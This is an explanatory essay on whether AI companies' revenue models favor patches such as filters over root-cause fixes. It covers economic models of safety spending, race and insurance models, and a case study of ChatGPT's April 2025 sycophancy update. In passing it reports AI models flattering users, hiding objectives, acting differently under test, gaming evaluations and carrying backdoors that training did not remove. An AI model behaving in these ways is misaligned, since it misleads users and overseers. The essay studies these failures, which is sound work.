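# Do commercial incentives favor patching AI failures over fixing their root causes?

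## What counts as a patch, what counts as a fix, and how AI companies earn money

AI companies regularly discover that a model does something it should not, such as giving harmful instructions, inventing facts, or reporting work as finished that it never did. The developer can patch the failure by stopping the bad output from reaching anyone, or fix it by changing whatever in the model's training or design produces it. The question is whether the way AI companies earn money leads them to prefer patching.

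Suppose a chatbot tells a user to double the dose of a painkiller if the first dose does not help. The developer can add a filter (also called a classifier), a separate model that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The chatbot still produces the same answer to the same question, and a user who words the question oddly may still receive it. Alternatively, the developer can find out why the chatbot gives this advice. Perhaps the people who rated answers during training preferred confident ones and knew too little pharmacology to notice the error. In that case, the developer can hire raters who know pharmacology and retrain the model so that it no longer gives the advice, even without a filter.

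The filter is a patch, meaning a measure that stops a failure from showing or doing harm but leaves its cause in place. Developers have to renew patches as models and attacks change. The retraining, if it works, is a root-cause fix, meaning a change to training, data or system design that removes the cause of the failure. Such a fix should also work for new inputs and later models.

Most real measures fall somewhere between a patch and a fix. Filters are close to pure patches, and so is monitoring, which means watching a model's use or actions to catch failures after they begin. Refusal training goes a little deeper. The developer trains the model on many dangerous requests paired with refusals so that it learns to decline. But this training doesn't remove the information about painkillers from the model, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past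 its safeguards.

Changing the reward signal goes deeper still. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company trains a second model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, then uses its scores to train the chatbot. Changing what earns a high score can alter behavior well beyond a list of forbidden topics. Dung and Mai (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only if raters can recognize a good answer and the scoring model represents their preferences accurately. A developer can also change the training data so that the model never learns the bad advice. The deepest changes are to the system's design. One proposal that Dung and Mai discuss, called Scientist AI, would replace goal-pursuing systems with one that only explains observations and answers questions, and that states its uncertainty explicitly.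 The hope is that a system without goals of its own would have less reason to deceive people or seek power.

A change to a model is only a patch if it leaves the cause of the failure in place. Dung and Mai distinguish methods that seek safety through training and design from methods, such as monitoring and adversarial testing, that limit harm from imperfect systems. This is close to the distinction between changing a model and adding protections around it. But they also cite an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a "backdoor", a bad behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Three standard training methods, used together, could not reliably remove the backdoor, even though all three changed the model. So a developer may believe it has fixed a failure that it has only patched, and the technique it used isn't enough to show which it has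 done.

### Where the money comes from

AI companies sell access to their models. Individuals mostly pay a flat monthly subscription. Businesses and software developers more often pay for each token (a short piece of text) that goes into or comes out of the model. Large customers sign enterprise contracts, and some companies, including OpenAI, also sell advertising.

The two best-known independent developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, though the two have historically calculated revenue differently (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put enterprise sales at roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue and called that revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. By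 mid-2026 Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025, according to its IPO prospectus (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

Investors' expectations matter about as much as sales do. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private and spends far more than it earns. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. OpenAI ended November with revenue running at about $50 billion a year, a projection from recent subscriptions and usage that can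 change quickly. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cited anonymous sources who said this was no higher than two months before and about 20% below the company's plan. At the time, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

### Two claims that sound alike

People who say that commercial incentives favor patches may mean that developers choose patches because they are cheaper, faster and easier to show to customers, regulators and the press. Or they may mean that someone earns recurring revenue from patches and would lose it if the failure went away.

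Either claim can be true without the other, so evidence for one does not establish the other. A company in a hurry may use a filter that makes no money for anyone. A vendor may profit from selling guardrails, the filters and monitoring tools that customers put around another company's model, while that model's developer works hard on a fix that would ruin the vendor's business. The second claim also sounds more sinister than most of the evidence can support.

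A filter usually costs the developer money, because it means running a second model alongside the first, and computing is already these companies' largest expense. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Tully. If filters made up just 1% of that bill (a number chosen only for illustration), they would cost $56 million a quarter. Filters also block some harmless requests by mistake. When the customer pays by use, the developer immediately loses the sale. Blocking a subscriber's request costs the developer nothing that day and even saves some computing, but the developer loses revenue later if the subscriber gets annoyed enough to cancel. Either way, the developer has a reason to want something better than the filter.

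Filters can also reduce revenue when they work. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to the $16.3 billion of the first half-year, that share is about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Catching those customers sooner would have meant giving up some of that money. But this is an incentive against deeper fixes as well as patches, so it does not by itself favor patches.

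### Why the market might favor patches

Much of the harm from an AI failure can fall on people who never bought the product, such as victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. Economists call this an externality, and a seller who does not pay for it has less reason to prevent it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. The company presumably could not pay for a loss that large either, so much of it would fall on the victims.

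A company's legal form may offset some of this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow development unless the whole industry did. A prospectus is a sales document, so some of what he noticed may be tone rather than policy. Still, a duty to balance interests leaves managers wide discretion and does not require them to prefer fixes to patches.

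If a developer works out why models give dangerous medical advice and publishes the answer, its rivals can use it for free. Economists call this benefit to others a spillover, and they have built formal models of how it affects spending on safety. A filter tuned to one company's product and traffic is probably less useful to anyone else. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that commercial incentives are often weaker for foundational safety science than for product improvements, especially when the benefits are diffuse or far off. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder explaining why its grants are needed, and it doesn't measure the gap. But the reasoning is standard economics, and it is the usual argument for paying researchers in advance (push funding) or promising money for a result (pull funding).

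Waiting for long-term benefits is especially hard for companies with bills to pay. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reported that the company cannot cancel 70% of that amount, or about $441 billion, even if sales fall short. OpenAI has to persuade investors while it misses its own targets. Under this pressure, a manager might well choose a filter that is ready this month over a research project that may produce results two models from now. This is an inference from the companies' finances, and none of these figures comes from a case in which a company dropped a fix to save money.

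Finally, a fix is much harder to verify than a patch. A developer can measure a filter by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail, and publish the share of attacks the filter blocked. To verify a fix, the developer has to show that the tendency has gone from the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic warned investors, in a passage Nolan quoted, that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If customers cannot tell whether a model has been fixed or only patched, they will not pay extra for the fix.

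### Why it might not

Unreliable products lose customers. Forlini reported that insiders blamed OpenAI's flat autumn partly on the poor reception of its model GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that people disliked. Because so much revenue comes from usage rather than long contracts, a business can quickly move its work to a rival. This incentive seems strong, but it covers only the failures that customers notice and mind, not those that they enjoy or that hurt only other people. The complaints about GPT-6.2 that Forlini described concerned how well it worked, including for coding, not harm to third parties.

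Some deep changes also pay for themselves. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system its safety tax, and Dung and Mai argue that the higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to proceed unsafely. Their extreme example is a ban on building anything more capable than the AI of 2010, which would be safe but which nobody would follow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, made models less harmful and much easier to use at moderate cost, and it became standard across the industry without companies needing to be persuaded. So the incentive may favor whichever measure has the lower tax, whether it is a patch or a fix.

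The companies also need to keep their staff. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it.

Patches can also be defended for reasons unrelated to money. When nobody knows a complete fix, engineers in most dangerous industries combine several imperfect protections, which is called defense in depth. Nuclear plants, for example, rely on sound normal operation, surveillance, and emergency plans. Dung and Mai show how several weak safeguards can be much safer than one strong one. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion (0.1^10), if they fail independently and an accident requires all ten to fail at once.

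This result depends almost entirely on the safeguards failing independently. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the risk goes back up to 10%, ten times the risk with the single good safeguard. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many failure modes are common to several of them. They therefore suggest that research should often favor a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it is less reliable on its own. This supports using filters and monitoring alongside better training, because they work so differently from it, but gives less support to adding another filter similar to those already in use.

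Companies' motives can be hard to infer from such decisions. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. Adding safeguards was sensible given this uncertainty. But the companies could also have held the models back, and commercial pressure may have influenced the decision to release more than the choice between a patch and a fix.

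### Four questions for each failure

General arguments do not settle the matter, since the incentives vary with the failure. Four questions help to tell the cases apart.

1. Who bears the harm? If paying customers do, complaints and cancellations give the developer a reason to act. If strangers do, the reason has to come from law, reputation or conscience.
2. Who pays for the measure? A developer that carries the cost of a filter would like to be rid of it. A vendor that sells the filter would not, and only there does the claim about recurring revenue apply.
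3. Does the measure survive the next model? Schmidt Sciences observes that mitigations do not carry over reliably between model families. One that needs rebuilding for every release is a patch, whatever its developer calls it.
4. Was a deeper fix known at the time? If it was, and the company passed it over, cost or haste becomes a plausible explanation. If it was not, the patch is no evidence of bad incentives, although one can still ask whether anyone had been paid to look for something better.

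## Economic models of how much companies spend on safety

A company that knows how to either patch a failure or fix its root cause has to weigh the cost of the patch, which recurs with every generation of models, against the cost of the fix, which it pays mostly at the start. A simple rule, with illustrative numbers in millions of dollars, shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose the patch costs *c* = 10 per generation and leaves harm of *P* = 100. The fix has a one-time cost of *F* = 200 and leaves harm of *H* = 20. It also has a safety tax of *t* = 5 per generation, perhaps because the fixed model answers more slowly. The company bears only a share *a* = 1/10 of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity.

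In a single generation, a company that uses the patch pays 10 for it and bears a tenth of the 100 in harm, for a total of 20. Once the fix is in place, the company pays the tax of 5 and bears a tenth of the 20 in harm, for a total of 7. The fix therefore saves it 13 per generation.

Later generations count for less. The fix survives each change of generation with probability *s* = 0.9, and once it fails the company is back to patching. The company also discounts the future, valuing a saving one generation away at *d* = 0.9 of the same saving today. The next generation's saving is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of this one's, the one after that 0.81², and so on. The series 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Multiplying this by 13 gives a fix worth about 68 to the company. In general, the company buys the fix if

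*F* < (*c* + *aP* − *t* − *aH*) / (1 − *ds*)

At a price of 200, the company patches, even though the fix is worth more than twice that to society. Society bears all the harm, so for society *a* = 1, the saving is 85 per generation, and the fix is worth about 447. The company would pay 200 only if its own saving reached 200 × 0.19 = 38 per generation. With these numbers its saving is 5 + 80*a*, so it switches to the fix once it bears more than about 41% of the harm.

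Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Worth to the company | Worth to society | Who would pay 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 447 | Society only |
| No discounting (*d* = 1) | 130 | 850 | Society only |
| The company bears half the harm (*a* = 0.5) | 237 | 447 | Both |
| The patch costs 40 instead of 10 | 226 | 605 | Both |
| The fix survives only half the time (*s* = 0.5) | 24 | 155 | Neither |
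| The patch leaves harm of 30 instead of 100 | 32 | 79 | Neither |

This company would patch even if it were perfectly patient, because it ignores 90% of the harm. So a company with plenty of money might choose the same patch as one running out of money. If the fix is unlikely to last, or if the patch already stops most of the harm, society should also prefer the patch at this price. An expensive patch gives the company more reason to choose the fix. Even a company that bore none of the harm would pay up to 26 for the fix so that it could stop paying for the patch. In the original example, a prize or grant would have to supply about 132 for the company to choose the fix.

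Such models have included the safety tax for some time. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the term to the researcher Paul Christiano, who used it in 2019. The paper defines the tax as a number measuring how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The tax can be negative when buyers want only safe products, as they probably do with self-driving cars. A negative tax also favors the fix in the rule above. The company would pay 200 for a fix that made its model more profitable by at least 20 per generation.

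The share *a* may be the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It is probably smallest for harms that Bengio and colleagues describe as diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

### When the developer sells to other companies

In the economic models described so far, the company that builds the AI model also answers for its mistakes, but these are often different companies. A travel agency may run a chatbot built on another company's model, and if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the customer will probably blame the agency. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to introduce an economic model in which several competing firms pay one provider for access to its language model.

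The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its access fee. After that, the firms can pay for more safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider, although Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable too.

More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The avoidable part of a firm's accident costs is *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of data, *b* is how much a shortage of data costs, and β determines how quickly the cost falls as *n* grows. If β were 0.5, a firm would need four times as much data to halve this cost. The provider's data is less relevant to each firm's work than the firm's own, but it helps every firm at once.

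Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it has a reason to prevent them because firms will pay more for a safer model. However, it has to buy safety data before it negotiates fees, and the negotiation then divides the gains. A provider that keeps only half of the gain will stop investing while another dollar of safety data would still bring the industry up to two dollars. The firms would be better off if they all paid the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee.

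Competition among the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Because the industry as a whole doesn't gain from this shift, each firm spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. If the firms' products are similar enough, they even spend more than would maximize the sum of profits and consumers' benefits from their purchases. With three firms, this happens only if the products score above about 0.78 on a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and with two firms it never happens. That sum leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, though, so the result doesn't show that firms are being too careful.

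More competition does not always lead to more safety, either, because it also reduces each firm's profits and therefore what the firm gains from cutting its costs. In Tsoy's model, making quite different products a little more alike can lower total investment.

The provider also invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token. Fees per token raise the firm's cost for each sale, so the firm sells less and the provider gains less from a safer model. Businesses mostly pay by the token, which leads to less investment in safety in this analysis.

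In this model, a minimum safety standard raises safety only if regulators set it above what the market already delivers. Firms then invest more, and the provider does not cut back. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, a weak standard could reduce safety, but Tsoy does not find this. If the standard is very strict, firms may stop using the AI model, or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents also raise investment but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both at taxpayers' expense.

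These results depend on the assumptions that enforcement is perfect and that extra safety data never makes a model less useful. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. For these errors, the economic model supports the view that the market gives firms some incentive to reduce them, because firms lose money when their chatbots misbehave.

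### When developers race

Models in which developers race each other deal mainly with catastrophes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the company down.

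If more companies shared the same total resources, each would have more rivals to beat and would devote a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI would arrive sooner and be more likely to end in disaster. This is almost the reverse of Tsoy's result about competing firms. The results seem to differ because Tsoy's firms win business by having fewer accidents, whereas a company in a race for AGI gains nothing over its rivals by being careful.

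The model also has a critical market size, the number of companies above which the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that number, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but the companies keep racing even above it. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a company that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster caused by another company, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This might explain why some executives invest billions in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. Common rules would relieve them of competitive pressure that they can't escape individually.

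Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes disaster less likely if the number of competitors is below the same cutoff, because companies can then afford both speed and safety, but more likely if the number is above it. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This recommendation would be strange in most industries, and it assumes that safety doesn't attract customers.

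In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much of the pressure to race comes from ignoring harm to others and how much comes from wanting to win. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower reduces the danger because it leaves more time for safety research.

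Gan asks how large this reduction must be for a company to accept another month of delay. If the three companies decided together, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because discounting makes a month's wait cost them that much. A company deciding alone requires about 8.3%, made up as follows.

- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, the same as before.
- The externality adds 0.50%. Each company counts only a third of the danger that the group would count, so a delay has to be three times as useful before the company will accept it.
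- The contest adds 7.5%. Arriving a month earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market, which is worth 2.5% to it, and the same factor of three applies.

The 7.5% depends on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. Gan adjusted the importance of arriving early until the model produced that result, so the figure doesn't measure how badly real companies want to win. Discounting and the externality explain only 0.75%, and the contest must account for the rest. Within the model, those two forces are too weak to explain such a fast race.

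The shares attributed to the contest and the externality also depend on which is removed first. In Gan's main scenario, the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% if all three companies follow the pace that suits them jointly. Removing the contest first closes 91% of that gap. Removing it after the externality closes only 39%, because the factor of three no longer multiplies the reward for winning. The average of the two figures is 65%. The 75% chance comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If it were 25%, the average would fall to 44%.

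Gan's externality also covers only the companies' effects on one another. The calculation leaves out losses to the rest of the world, so the result cannot show that harm to strangers matters less than the desire to win. In the rule for patches and fixes, those omitted losses are most of what makes *a* small.

The two race models differ on whether one careful company can help. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors expect rivals to slow down when a company credibly commits to more caution. In Gan's main scenario, rivals ignore a small amount of restraint and only partly match a large amount, so a rule that binds everyone achieves much more.

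Gan models three companies, with each one's safety effort fixed at 5% of its computing power. Forcing all three to raise it to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because they respond by developing AI faster. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Based on this result, Gan expects the accord to have little effect on speed.

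### Liability and insurance

When a company bears too little of the harm, liability law increases its share by letting victims sue. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) derives the amount of private liability that would make waiting worthwhile for companies racing toward AGI. This amount is a threshold like the 0.41 at which the company in the example changes its decision.

A company cannot pay out more than it has, so once a judgment is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one is no extra deterrent. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The standard remedy is compulsory insurance, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether it would work for AI. The insurer bases the premium on risk, so the company pays something toward a possible disaster every year and pays less if it takes more care. The law has to require this insurance because nobody voluntarily insures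 against losses they would never have to pay. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that judgment-proof companies did take less care and that compulsory insurance could help. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, and less where fear of losing sales already makes companies careful.

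Competition may be a bigger problem than judgment-proofness, and Trout gives it more weight. Trout concluded that the largest technology companies could pay a sudden $20 billion bill, but many AI startups could not. Anthropic's stock market debut alone has since raised about four times that much. Trout argues that a startup is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than from a rare disaster, so it spends its money on keeping up.

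Making companies pay for harm also does not make them count the benefits of their research to rivals. Suppose that three identical companies suffer from the same failure, and that any of them can copy a fix once one has found it. The fix costs 600 and is worth about 1,342 to society. But even a company that bears all the harm from its own model values the fix at only about 447, so it patches and hopes that another company will pay for the fix. If the three split the cost, each pays 200 and all of them gain.

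A shared insurer could organize this. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout suggests that compulsory catastrophe insurance for AI could lead to a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders. Such an insurer would benefit from any research that reduced claims, whichever company used it.

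This would not help all research equally. Trout concedes that insurers cannot be expected to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they already cover. Trout thinks it would help work such as controlling untrustworthy AI agents, testing for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The first two are closer to catching and containing failures than to removing their causes. Insurers can also offer discounts only for precautions they can see, which favors filters because fixes to root causes are harder to verify. So compulsory insurance could increase spending on safety and still favor patches.

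Some losses may be too large for any insurer to cover. For these, Trout (2024) proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. Some of the money would go to safety research through a matching scheme that favors projects with several backers. Under the standard formula, a project that received $1 million from each of three developers would end up with $9 million, while one that received $3 million from a single developer would get no public money. This addresses spillovers directly, but developers would still choose the projects and may see little reason to support research that could make their current products obsolete.

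### Safety as a single quantity

Most of these models treat safety as one thing that a company can buy more or less of. Tsoy models it as an amount of training data, Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors as whatever resources the company does not spend on speed, and Gan as a fixed share of computing power. None of them lets a company choose between a filter and retraining, so they cannot show that companies prefer patches. They can support the claim that companies spend too little on safety, at least under certain assumptions, but a company that spends too little might just as well have too few filters.

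Research on ordinary software comes a little closer. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that can release a program with bugs and repair it afterward. In the published version, *Sell First, Fix Later*, a repair costs about the same to produce however many customers install it, so a company with a large market has more reason to release early and repair later. But these repairs remove the bug, so they are late fixes by the definitions used here. An AI filter also costs money every time it runs, which weakens the argument about large markets.

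Early release isn't necessarily bad for customers. In a model by Arora and colleagues, a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one whose product offers more value releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but spends more on repairing them.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) divides security spending between finding weaknesses before attackers do and making repairs after an attack. Faster repairs can shorten a break-in without making one less likely. The model also allows for both repairs that block only one attack and repairs that cover a whole family of related attacks, which is close to the difference between patching a failure and fixing its root cause.

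Their mathematics shows that patching one attack at a time can be enough if the number of possible attacks is finite, testing has some chance of finding each one, every repair works, and no later update undoes a repair. If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing has a 1% chance of finding any given one, about 990 rounds are enough for a 95% chance of having blocked them all. If new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because models accept longer inputs, each attack may eventually be blocked while others may always remain open. The condition that updates never undo a repair is also hard to meet, given Schmidt Sciences' observation that mitigations do not carry over reliably between model families.

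*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) distinguishes between penalizing the failures that a monitor detects and removing the reward that causes them, but it models training and does not cover what companies spend.

The rule at the start of this section distinguishes patches from fixes, but it assumes that the patch leaves far more harm. A broad filter might instead block nearly everything, while retraining might only partly succeed. If the patch left harm of 20 and the fix left 100, the fix would save the company 5 − 80*a* per generation, which is negative once the company bears more than about 6% of the harm. Stricter liability would then push the company toward the patch. None of these models uses real figures for what a company spent on a filter, what retraining would have cost or how much harm each would have left. Without such figures, the direction of the incentive has to be worked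 out separately for each failure.

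## ChatGPT's flattery: a failure that users like

Companies have a reason to fix failures that customers dislike, but many people enjoy flattery and may reward a chatbot for it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model praises or agrees with users it should correct. In the best-known case, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

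### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, some based on whether an answer is correct or safe and others on whether users like it. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI does not measure how much the button signal contributed, so it may have been just one of several causes.

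The update did well in most of the tests before its release. Its results were generally good in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their ratings and usage with other people's. These users seemed to like the update. But because the model had just been trained in a way that taught it to seek approval, a test that measured approval was a poor check on it.

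Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI chose to release the model because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease.

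The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the passages of its report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The decision sounds more commercial in this account than in OpenAI's. In both accounts, users' reactions counted for more than the testers' judgment.

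By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Both measures were sensible patches, since retraining would have left people with the flattering model for longer.

OpenAI also named deeper causes. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, it added that it had lacked a test for sycophancy and promised to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Changing the reward could fix the root cause. A test makes the problem harder to ignore but does not remove its cause. Experts told Fortune (2025) that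 fully solving the problem would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### How approval becomes flattery

Suppose a user believes something false. Before training on human feedback, a chatbot sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects the mistake. If raters choose the answer that agrees more often than the one that corrects, the scoring model learns to score agreement higher. Training the chatbot to earn high scores then makes it agree more often.

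In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how this affects a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their idealized version, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

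The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into scores. If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one with probability *p*, and the answers differ in no other way that matters, the agreeing answer's score will be ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) higher. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by (*p*/(1 − *p*))^β.

The table applies this formula to a model that initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. The numbers are only illustrative.

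| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if 60% of raters prefer it | Agreement if 40% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

So a mild preference among raters can turn into a strong habit in the model. If raters prefer corrections, the same process makes the model more likely to correct users.

For each test prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available scoring models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates produced more flattery on those prompts and less on the others. Training on approval therefore makes a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

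Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, would keep agreement at 20% no matter how strongly training optimized for the score. They prove that the right penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But it would not remove any flattery the model started with. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They have not yet tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

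OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble from approval data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also favored truthful answers. When the researchers used a scoring model to pick the best of several answers, they got more truthful ones if they first told the model that the user wanted the truth. At least a partial remedy therefore existed 18 months before the April update.

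*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a more recent paper by researchers at Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters are less to blame than this implies. In each of the three collections of human ratings it examined, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right.

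For false claims about morals and relationships, the gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on competing answers. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was 2.3 points in favor of less agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate answers to their own questions would reward agreement more, because they hold the mistaken belief in the question. The results fit this conjecture but don't prove it, because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

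If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up buttons are a particularly bad source of approval data, because the people pressing them are the ones the model flattered. OpenAI could reduce the problem by relying more on independent raters, but it would have to pay them, while users rate responses for free.

### Whether users punish flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how common flattery was in 11 models. On requests for advice and descriptions of harmful actions, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of a set of disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

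The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a flattering or a critical chatbot.

People who talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, they were 43% to 62% more convinced and 21% to 28% less willing. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of the flattering group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

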